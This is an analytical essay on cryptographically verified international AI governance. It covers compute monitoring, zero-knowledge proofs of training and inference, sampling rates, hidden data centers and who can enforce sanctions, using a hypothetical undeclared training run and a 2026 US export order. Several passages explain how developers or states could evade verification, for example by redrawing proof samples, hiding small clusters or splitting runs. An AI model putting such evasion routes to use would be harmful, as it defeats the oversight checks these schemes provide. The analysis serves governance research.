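# Detection and Enforcement in Cryptographically Verified AI Governance

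## Why detecting a violation does not settle what follows

Proposals for cryptographically verified AI governance would let outsiders check whether AI developers and states follow agreed rules without seeing their models, data or code. The checks rely on cryptographic proofs, messages that chips sign with built-in keys, and measuring devices attached to data centers. Most research on these tools is about detection, meaning how an outsider could learn that someone broke a rule. Enforcement is a separate matter, which covers what happens to the violator afterwards and who has the power to make it happen.

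In a hypothetical case, two rival powers and a dozen smaller states have signed an agreement requiring developers to report in advance any AI training run above 10^25 arithmetic operations. In one of the two rival states, a cloud company owns a data center with 20,000 advanced AI chips, bought from a foreign supplier, and rents it to an AI developer. Monitoring devices show that the chips worked together for sixty days on a single job that nobody reported. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the 20,000 chips performed about 4 × 10^25 operations over the sixty days, four times the reporting threshold. The monitoring system has worked as designed, but the developer, the cloud company and the state have so far faced no consequences.

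### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training each of the largest models at the time took tens of thousands of leading chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

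That physical bulk makes monitoring plausible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for watching compute rather than data or algorithms: frontier models need huge amounts of it; large installations are easy to notice; an authority can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data and code; inspectors can count chips and measure their output; and few companies make or control the hardware. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

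How visible a data center is depends on its size. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellites can usually detect it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a shipping container. The data center in the invented case is twice the size of the 10,000-chip facility, and its owner has not tried to hide it. A state that did try might succeed. The paper cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and its 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study. Public records are also incomplete. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner but has located the buildings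 that house only about 15 percent.

For such reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret buildings. It also notes that developers may soon be able to split one training run across several distant sites, none of which would stand out on its own.

Knowing where the chips are does not show what they compute. The research describes two roles in checking this. The Prover must show that it is following the rules, and the Verifier checks its claims. Harack and colleagues have states in mind as Provers, but the term applies equally well to companies. A third role matters more here, that of the Enforcer, who penalizes a violator or stops the violation. Sometimes one body is both Verifier and Enforcer, as when a national regulator inspects a factory and then fines it.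 In the invented case, the developer and its home state are Provers, an international agency is the Verifier, and there is no Enforcer yet.

Verifiers have traditionally relied on conventional inspection, in which people visit sites, read records and interview staff. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for eighteen on-site inspections a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts uniquely numbered seals on nuclear material so that its inspectors can tell whether anyone has moved it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspection would work in a data center. Inspectors would check chip identifiers against a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, look for tampering and review records of large training runs.

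The drawback of inspectors is that they see and remember much that has nothing to do with the rule. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts this with privacy-preserving computation. Both sides can read the checking code before it runs on private data and satisfy themselves that it will pass on the result and retain nothing else. No one can get that assurance about a person. This improves how the Verifier learns something, but a cryptographic check still ends in a finding, as an inspector's report does.

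### Six steps from a finding to a sanction

Arms control practitioners have long split the process into parts. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, separates monitoring, which is the gathering of data, from verification in the strict sense, which is a political judgment about whether a party is complying, and both of these from enforcement. A finer division shows where the difficulties lie. Between the monitoring data in the invented case and the end of the affair there are six steps:

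1. Find: someone detects that a large run took place and that no declaration covers it.
2. Attribute: someone establishes who was behind it, which could be the developer, a customer of the developer, the cloud company or the government.
3. Judge: a body with the standing to do so rules on whether the run broke the agreement, and how seriously.
4. Decide: one or more Enforcers choose a sanction, meaning any cost imposed for a violation, from a fine or a loss of chip supply to military force.
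5. Carry out: someone puts the sanction into effect and keeps it there.
6. Lift: someone determines that the violator has come back into compliance, and ends the sanction.

Cryptography helps mainly with the first step and partly with the second. A signed message from a chip can tie a computation to a particular machine and, through an ownership register, to the company that bought it. Cryptography cannot show who gave the order or whether ministers knew. Similar tools could help at the sixth step by confirming that the violation has stopped. People must still do the judging and deciding, and most of the carrying out, although some proposed chip designs would restrict a violator automatically.

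Under the treaties that Ifft describes, inspectors in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep their visits calm and partly because a fair verdict may need information from elsewhere. The member states decide whether a violation occurred, acting through a commission, an executive council or a board of governors. They also have to judge how serious it is. Ifft puts missed deadlines and incomplete data at one end and breaches of real military significance at the other, with violations in between that matter chiefly because the press or a parliament has seized on them. The developer in the invented case would presumably argue for the mild end, saying that a clerk forgot to file the declaration or that the "single job" was really a batch of small ones. Better evidence leaves less room for such arguments but does not rule them out. The Stockholm International Peace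 Research Institute (SIPRI) observed of older treaties that assessing noncompliance takes far more than displaying a satellite photograph of a forbidden object, and that the political atmosphere always affects the assessment.

Time also passes between the steps. Harack and colleagues distinguish between when the Prover applies a rule, when it commits to a record of what it did, when the Verifier can check that record, and when enforcement happens. Verifiers generally want short gaps, but Provers may want long ones because old secrets are less dangerous to expose. If the check in the invented case comes only after the sixty days are over, the Enforcer can no longer stop the run and has to deal with a finished model that its owner can copy.

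### Iklé's question

Debate over nuclear arms control around 1960 was similarly lopsided, with much work on how to detect violations and little on their consequences. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

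Iklé (1961) made this argument well known in the *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection—What?*, writing that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In the invented case, all three are possible without casting doubt on the evidence. The developer's home state could discourage a reaction by threatening to halt exports to any country that joins in. The developer could circumvent a ban on chip sales by ordering through a shell company. Or the two could absorb the penalty, accepting the fine and the lost trade because the model is worth more.

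Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé considered the possible reactions to a violation and found most of them weak. He thought world opinion was nearly useless, because the public forgets quickly and its anger seldom leads to political or military changes that hurt the violator. He saw some role for economic and political sanctions, but expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also expected sanctions to fade, because the injured country would not want to endanger its other long-term policies over a violation already accomplished. International organizations might help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

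That left military measures, which Iklé divided into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures return both sides to where they stood before the agreement. Iklé described their weakness as a deterrent as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A violator gains if it escapes detection and, if caught, is no worse off than if there had never been a treaty. Even if detection is 99 percent certain and restoration always follows, cheating offers a small chance of gain and no chance of loss. With punitive measures, the injured country concludes that its rival is hostile, gives up restraint and builds up its forces, so the violator may end up weaker than if it had complied.

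In AI, a restorative response would have the rival power train a model of the same size. That might eventually restore the balance, but the violator would keep a head start and the limit on large training runs would be gone. A punitive response would have to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, and Iklé insisted that this also burdens the punisher. He wrote of a "double sacrifice": a heavier defense budget and a greater risk of military competition. The violator has to believe that others will accept that sacrifice, and no monitoring system, however accurate, can create that belief.

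Iklé set out what he called a program to deter evasion, though he was pessimistic about its chances. Roberts therefore rejects the way opponents of arms control have sometimes quoted Iklé, as though his question were rhetorical and the answer were "nothing".

### What had changed by 2001

Forty years after Iklé wrote, Roberts found far more tools for dealing with violations. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling compliance disputes. The UN Security Council had become the last resort for several major treaties, a role Iklé had hardly foreseen.

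Other changes also made enforcement harder, and several apply to AI. Iklé had a nuclear test ban in mind, where a test either happened or did not. Later treaties covered civilian industry, where the same laboratory or chemical plant may serve both permitted and forbidden ends, and AI data centers are an extreme case of this. Treaties also grew from two main parties to many, and a violation that frightens one member may not worry another. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. A smaller signatory in the invented case could likewise decide that an undeclared training run on another continent is not its concern.

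Many US allies had come to distrust American accusations after Washington could not substantiate several of them, though Roberts suspects that some governments also disputed the evidence because it was easier than agreeing to penalties. Cryptography might help here as well as in finding violations, because any government could check a proof for itself without having to trust the accuser. That would remove an excuse for inaction, and perhaps some honest doubt, but it would not make governments more willing to bear the cost of penalties.

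He concluded overall that the problem had hardly changed, although its context had changed fundamentally. There were few recorded cases of anyone restoring a violator to compliance, other than through a change of regime. The US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) later took up Iklé's question in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study of four historical violations. For each case, NIPP (2021) asked, among other things, what the violator could use to "inhibit, fend off, or withstand a response", which is close to Iklé's own list of escapes.

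### Where the AI studies stop

Writing on AI often moves straight from detection to enforcement. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, states in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that verification enables trust, accountability and enforcement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists deterrence among the functions of verification. Iklé's objection applies to both, because verification only makes enforcement possible, and deterrence depends on whether anyone acts on the violations it detects.

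The main technical studies are more careful, and mostly do not address enforcement. Wasil and colleagues call it an important, separate question and leave it to future work, though they say small-scale chip smuggling should bring a milder response than an unauthorized training run. Scher and Thiergart declare it out of scope. Harack and colleagues exclude most of it because it includes everything states can do to one another, up to war. They do cover enforcement that is part of the verification design: chips that need a license to run, hardware that disables itself when someone moves it, and the choice of whose territory holds the equipment, since a state that quits an agreement might seize equipment on its territory. They do not claim that these features would be enough to make an agreement credible.

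Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to the subject and use "enforcement" in their subtitle, but they mean technical controls such as chip tracking, export restrictions and shutting down a monitored facility. Their analysis ends at detection and does not cover the institutions that would settle disputes and penalize violators. They acknowledge this and list the remaining questions: who runs the control regime, what triggers a response, and what response would deter violations.

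This division of labor is reasonable, since a violation must be detected before anyone can punish it. But some of the studies' own technical questions can't be answered until someone decides how violations will be punished. Harack and colleagues ask how certain a Verifier must be that a Prover is complying, and reply that political actors will have to decide. That decision depends partly on the sanction. An agency that can only send a warning letter may act on a suspicious power reading, whereas a government considering an attack on a data center needs far stronger grounds. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. With that much will, finding the violation might be the hard part. Iklé questioned whether such will survives once the violation is an accomplished fact and punishing it has become burdensome.

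## What a cryptographic proof can and cannot show

How sure a government can be before it acts depends on what a check establishes. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case had followed the rules and declared its sixty-day run in advance, stating the training procedure, the data and the total compute. The international agency wants to confirm the declaration, while the developer wants to keep its model, data and code private. Cryptography can largely satisfy both, but it helps much less when a developer declares nothing.

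### Checking a declared run, step by step

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang set out a design for such a check in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). Nobody has built it, and they estimate that a working proof of concept would take about three years, but the design shows how the parts would work together.

The check begins before training, when the developer commits to its training specification, its dataset and the model's initial weights (the numbers that training will adjust). It runs them through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the result. Changing a single letter of a file produces a completely different string, and finding a second file with the same string is practically impossible, so publishing the string ties the developer to the files without revealing them. The developer hashes large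 files in pieces, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single string remains. This arrangement, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer show later that one piece belonged to a dataset of a billion pieces by revealing about thirty hashes.

During the run, the chips adjust the weights in many small steps. At every step they also hash six intermediate results in each layer of the network. A log chains each step's hashes to those of the step before, so the developer cannot change an early entry without detection. To repeat a step later, the developer must also store weights. One copy takes about 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1. Copies from the last hundred steps take 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a cluster that trains such models. To repeat older steps, the developer needs either every copy or saved checkpoints from which it can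 replay the run exactly.

The auditor then signs the log to freeze it before a random draw picks the steps to check, because a developer that knew the draw in advance could do honest work on those steps alone. The auditor loads the stored weights and repeats each chosen step on its own machines, and the results must match the logged hashes. Even a tiny difference changes the hash, which is a problem because ordinary AI training rarely gives exactly the same result twice. The order in which thousands of parallel additions finish affects the rounding. Forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 percent.

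So far every record comes from the developer, which could invent a consistent log for a run that never took place while its chips did something else. The design therefore adds an independent source of evidence. In the stronger version, the auditor installs a network tap that hashes the data passing between servers, and the developer's log has to match those hashes. The weaker version relies on attestation, in which a chip on the server's network card uses its built-in key to sign a message stating what software it ran. Existing clusters could adopt this version sooner, but an adversary that tampers with the card's firmware or supply chain could defeat it. Neither version covers traffic inside a single server.

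The auditor still has to learn whether the repeated steps matched, without seeing the numbers in them. A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. Roughly, the developer's software rewrites the computation as a long list of equations and encodes the numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if the equations hold at a point that the developer could not predict, they almost certainly hold everywhere. Random masking values keep the numbers secret. Where such proofs require too much computation, the auditor could repeat the steps on a small cluster that both sides physically guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this option.

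By design, the agency learns only whether the sampled steps match the declaration. Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree on a short list of claims for outsiders to check and withhold everything else, including weights and customer data. One such claim could be that total compute stays below a stated limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider checking this the most immediate use.

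The design would cost the developer an estimated $2 million to $10 million extra on a $100 million training run, not counting the work of producing the proofs. It covers only the initial training of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every word. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time, training by reinforcement learning, or runs split across several data centers. This is a serious gap because frontier developers increasingly rely on the first two.

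### How many segments to check

Repeating the whole run would double the cost of training, so the Verifier samples. If a fraction f of the logged segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, and s independent choices are all honest with probability (1 − f)^s. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, chance of catching at least one. In the invented case, the agency could divide the sixty days into 86,400 one-minute segments. The 300 checks would then repeat five hours of work, about a third of one percent of the run. The chance of detection doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks would work just as well on a year-long run with the same share of false segments.

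Small violations are much harder to catch. If the developer spent a single hour training on forbidden data, only 60 of the 86,400 segments would be false, and 300 checks would have a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Reaching 95 percent would take about 4,300 checks, or three days of repeated computation. Enforcing a ban on a particular dataset therefore requires heavier sampling than confirming only that the run as a whole was the declared one.

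The formula also assumes that the Prover gets only one draw. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the same formula in a system that lets AI providers prove which model answered a customer. No auditor takes part in its fully public version, so the software derives the draw from a hash of the provider's own records. Anyone can confirm the draw later, but a dishonest provider could keep altering its records and redrawing until a draw missed the false work. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and aims to keep the overall chance of success below 2^−40, about one in a trillion. That takes 105 samples in each of three pools if half of the work is false, and 691 if a tenth is.

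The default threshold is one half, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. This suits Song's aim of catching providers that hand whole requests to a cheaper model, but it would be far too loose for a treaty. Passing always depends on a threshold, which the parties have to choose.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

Proofs have advanced fastest for inference, the running of a finished model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given reply. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that does something similar without hiding the weights. It is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter than zkLLM, a 2024 system, though part of the gain comes from a faster chip.

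Training is harder to prove. Each step includes a backward pass, which calculates how to change every weight, and a large run has many steps. A 2024 system called Kaizen proves full training steps, but only for a small image-recognition network. Fine-tuning, in which a developer makes limited adjustments to a finished model, is easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step when the developer changes only a small set of added weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four days. VeriLoRA, another fine-tuning system, works on larger models but takes longer per step.

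*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model scores on a test, without proving the training steps. The auditor chooses the type of test, the developer commits to the model, and the auditor then reveals the questions, so the developer cannot train for them.

The following figures come from different hardware and different tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison.

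| System | What it proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Which model wrote a reply | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion in use at a time | 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on one H100 |
| *Sable* | The same, without hiding the weights | 32 billion | 16 to 24 milliseconds per token |
| Song's system | Sampled parts of the computation behind a reply | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds |
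| Liang and colleagues' system | A finished model's test score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | 882 seconds |

FlashProve is impressive on size, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving still takes about 72 times as much work per GPU as ordinary use of the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At that overhead, a provider could prove a sample of its replies. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify rules on the pace of AI development. They could, for instance, confirm that the model in service is the one that outside evaluators tested, but they would not show how it was trained.

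The result from Liang and colleagues has the same limit. Their proof does not cover training, so a model from an undeclared run could pass their test as easily as one from a declared run. This is also why their total time, which they calculated by adding up timings for separate operations, does not grow with the length of training. They warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

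Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a full proof of training would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training run. In the invented case, that would take the same 20,000 chips about 82,000 years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the estimate for existing methods, but attribute the overhead to the way those methods prove every operation in exact whole numbers. AI chips round their results, so the proof covers a whole-number copy of the model instead of the one that ran. The copy's results can diverge from the original's, and Song points out that an honest provider may then be unable to produce a proof.

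Their proposed remedy is to sample operations and check the chips' actual rounded arithmetic. Song's system provides some evidence that this can work. It checks rounded arithmetic directly, and tests on five models produced no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. But those tests involved inference, and the complete proofs were for models far smaller than frontier models. Low-overhead zero-knowledge verification of a frontier training run is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

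### Compute that nobody declared

All of this applies only to work that the Prover has chosen to report. Song states that a valid proof shows that the provider holds a record of a compliant computation, but not which machine performed it. The proof also does not show what other machines were doing.

Baker and colleagues build their analysis around the distinction between declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, a Verifier must confirm that models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a safety test. For undeclared uses, it must confirm that known data centers have no unexplained computing time and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

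At a known data center, the Verifier can estimate from power meters and other sensors how much the chips computed, then subtract the work that the developer declared and proved. In the invented case, the data center can perform 4 × 10^25 operations in sixty days, so a secret run of 10^25 operations in that time would use a quarter of its capacity and leave an obvious gap. If the developer spread the same run over eight months, it would use only about 6 percent. Whether the agency noticed would depend on how precisely it could estimate the power and computing time that the declared work should have needed. Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the open research problems.

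A hidden data center also escapes the bookkeeping. It has no log, tap or meter, and it submits no proof. The agency never requested anything from it, so no check fails. Finding it depends on older methods: tracking chips from the factory, studying electricity use and satellite images, and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

These methods are a large part of the scheme Baker and colleagues propose. It has six largely independent layers, three technical (security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters) and three based on people (whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). The technical layers could give the most precise evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems. States could set up whistleblower programs and interviews with little preparation, but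 the success of these programs and interviews depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's study also notes that whistleblowers have exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries.

Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They find that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would require major investment in monitoring equipment. The two assessments are compatible if the agreement concerns large, known data centers, which are an easier problem than hidden ones.

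### Why detection fails first at small sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI chips into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. They ask how each task changes as violations require fewer chips.

Monitored sites remain manageable because inspectors and devices watch each chip individually, and in the worst case someone can cut the power. New chips also remain manageable because few companies make them. Three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Hidden sites become harder to find as they shrink, because more ordinary buildings resemble them.

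Epoch AI could not trace roughly 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. A million chips would fill fifty data centers of the size in the invented case, though nothing suggests that the missing chips are all in one place or that anyone is hiding them.

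One experimental program for finding data centers in satellite images detected every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the 10,000-chip level, and missed all four that drew less. With so few smaller sites, the exact cutoff is uncertain, but cooling equipment does reveal large clusters. A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers, which only 3 percent of U.S. commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have.

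Electricity records have the same limitation. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, which is enough to power 100 chips. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also use about a tenth of a megawatt.

How much this matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. At the speed assumed in the invented case, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days, 1,000 chips would need more than nine months, and 100 chips nearly eight years. So if the limit is 10^25, the sites that are hardest to find would also be slow to reach it. But the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10^24 operations, which 1,000 hidden chips could reach in a month.

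They also expect limits to come down, because better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less compute. Detection could therefore get worse even as monitoring equipment improves.

### Who can check the result

Governments that distrust an accuser will want to examine the evidence themselves, and verification methods differ greatly in how far they allow this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum, discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and chips, taps and meters under infrastructure. The three approaches also require trust in different people.

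A publicly checkable proof requires the least trust. A smaller signatory in the invented case could check one on an ordinary computer. FlashProve's proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread, and Song's program checks one type of proof in about 10 milliseconds.

The signatory does have to trust the program. FlashProve's developers wrote a second, slower checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the two agreed on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise an exact match between the published paper, the Lean version and the code people run. People can also be a weak point. With the test-score proofs of Liang and colleagues, an outsider can confirm the arithmetic but has to trust that the auditor did not leak the questions to the developer beforehand.

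Attestation depends on the chip's maker. Anyone with the maker's public key can confirm that a signature is genuine, but Song notes that the signature's value depends on the security of the maker's root keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to physical snooping. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see this dependence as a liability for international agreements, because only a handful of companies make the chips. If the foreign supplier in the invented case were based in the rival power, the developer's home state could claim that the supplier had forged the incriminating messages, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had. Network taps and meters avoid dependence on one company only if both sides have vetted the devices and can protect them from tampering.

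Intelligence findings are the hardest to share. A state can gather them without anyone's permission, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties find them harder to verify, and a government may refuse to show its evidence to avoid exposing a source. Commercial satellite images, building permits and company documents are more open, and Epoch AI used all three to confirm details of the data centers it located. These sources work best for large sites that nobody is trying to hide.

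The evidence that the most members can check therefore covers only declared compute. Smaller signatories could confirm the developer's declared run themselves, but evidence of a hidden data center may come from one or two intelligence services, so they might have to trust a rival's claim. A challenge inspection, in which an agency visits a suspected site at a member's request, could produce evidence that other members can examine, provided that the accused state lets the inspectors in.

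## What it means for enforcement to be centralized

Enforcement involves several steps, and different actors can block it at different steps. A state, for example, can turn inspectors away. One official may control one step while dozens of governments share control of the next, so it helps to look at each step separately before calling enforcement centralized.

### Counting who can act and who can block

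Enforcement is centralized when one actor, or a few that must agree, can both decide on a sanction and carry it out. Power over a violator lies in the last four of the six steps: judging, deciding on a sanction, carrying it out and lifting it. For each of these steps, one can count how many actors can take it alone and how many can block it, and note which violators are out of reach.

Voting rules show why the number of members needed to impose a sanction should be counted separately from the number needed to block one. The invented agreement has fourteen members, the two rival powers and a dozen smaller states. If k of n members must agree to a sanction, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. Under a simple majority, eight members can act and seven can block. Under a two-thirds rule, it takes ten to act and five to block. Unanimity treats all members alike but lets any one of them block, including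 the accused. If each member may impose sanctions on its own, any of the fourteen can act alone and nobody can stop them all. That is as decentralized as the agreement can get, but it also lets any of the fourteen governments punish by mistake or for its own reasons.

Enforcement depends on more than votes, because punishing someone takes legal authority, practical capacity and information, and different actors often hold these. A small signatory may have the legal right to restrict trade with the developer's home state but sell nothing that state needs. The chip supplier could refuse further orders immediately but has no legal authority to rule on a treaty violation. The international agency has the monitoring data but cannot punish anyone.

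Cryptographic verification mostly changes who has the information:

| | Conventional inspection | Cryptographic verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | Inspectors | The Prover's machines, and devices that both sides have vetted |
| Who can check it | Those who may see the inspectors' records | Anyone, for a public proof; for signatures and meters, anyone who trusts the hardware |
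| What else the Verifier learns | Often a great deal | Little, if the design works |
| Who judges and decides | Whoever the law or treaty names | The same |
| Who carries out the sanction | States, regulators and firms | The same, unless the chips restrict themselves |
| How a Prover can resist | Refuse entry | Submit no proof, or compute elsewhere |

### The argument that coercion stays centralized

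The unchanged rows of the table suggest a general argument:

1. Rules on dangerous training need a credible consequence for breaking them.
2. The consequence must reach the strongest party that might break them.
3. Only a few actors can impose a consequence on that party.
4. A new way of finding violations does not change who those actors are.

If all four premises hold, a few actors will keep the power to coerce, no matter how good the cryptography becomes. There is a serious objection to each premise.

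Competition tempts even well-meaning developers to neglect risks, and malicious ones may care little about a rule nobody enforces, as Baker and colleagues observe, so a credible consequence seems clearly necessary. Some parties may also need reassurance more than threats. Harack and colleagues see verification largely as a way for states to escape a deadlock in which each would accept limits if it could be sure that the others would too. They give the example of new methods for verifying missiles, which widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

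A hypothetical example shows when reassurance is enough. Suppose each of two rivals values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, racing together at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. Neither gains by cheating a rival that complies. Each does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, and reliable verification can raise that belief well above half without any threat. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Verification must then be backed by a consequence for cheating, even if that is only the prospect that the rival will stop holding back too.

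People who want to slow AI development disagree about which of these situations they are in. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that values being first that much, or suspects that its rival does, will want more than reassurance.

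Consequences for violations must reach the strongest party because it can train the most dangerous models, and weaker parties have little reason to accept limits from which it is exempt. But nobody has to punish a state that cannot get the chips for a forbidden run. Export controls deny chips in this way, and Amodei pairs his proposals for domestic law with continued controls on China. Verification could make such denial more selective. Baker and colleagues note that American controls on high-end chips cover more than a dozen countries and restrict harmless uses along with military ones, and that checks on how buyers use their chips might replace some of these blanket bans.

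However, denial does little about chips already delivered. The 20,000 chips in the invented case are in the developer's home state, and refusing to sell more would not stop the next run on them. Denial also depends on the few companies and governments that control the chip supply, so it replaces one small group of Enforcers with another.

Usually only a few actors can impose consequences on a superpower, but a company can face them from its home government, customers, suppliers and courts. Amodei wants to preserve several of these checks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses passages in which he argues that a US federal law should be a floor that states may exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. A developer could then face action from a federal agency, fifty state governments and private plaintiffs,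 none of which would need the others' permission. Lawsuits are poorly suited to undeclared training runs, though, because the liability Amodei describes covers harm that companies cause through lack of reasonable care, and a run that broke a reporting rule may not have harmed anyone yet.

Public evidence is the main reason to think that new ways of finding violations could also change the Enforcers. A government with the authority and capacity to act could respond to a failed public proof without waiting for a great power to share its intelligence. False accusations would become riskier, because other governments could repeat the check and embarrass the accuser. An Enforcer that never sees the developer's model and code cannot use them to help a competitor or its own military program.

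Verification changes the information that actors have. Occasionally an actor lacked only that information, and it becomes a new Enforcer. But checking a proof gives no leverage to a small state that has nothing to withhold. Verification can also add to an Enforcer's capacity. Baker and colleagues point out that a register of where the large data centers are could also guide enforcement against them.

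### A company under its own government

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can act against a company on its own territory. The case shows who held each of the four powers, although it concerned finished models rather than a training run and involved no cryptographic check.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

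The department used a tool it had developed for other goods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces the likely authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately notify a company that it needs a license for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers connected with China, but had not previously used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

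The evidence Anthropic saw was thin. The company said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described a way around the model's safeguards only verbally. It examined what it believed was the underlying report and said other public models could do the same things. None of this delayed the sanction, because officials had the authority and capacity to impose it. Better evidence would have mattered only if someone with the power to block the order had required it.

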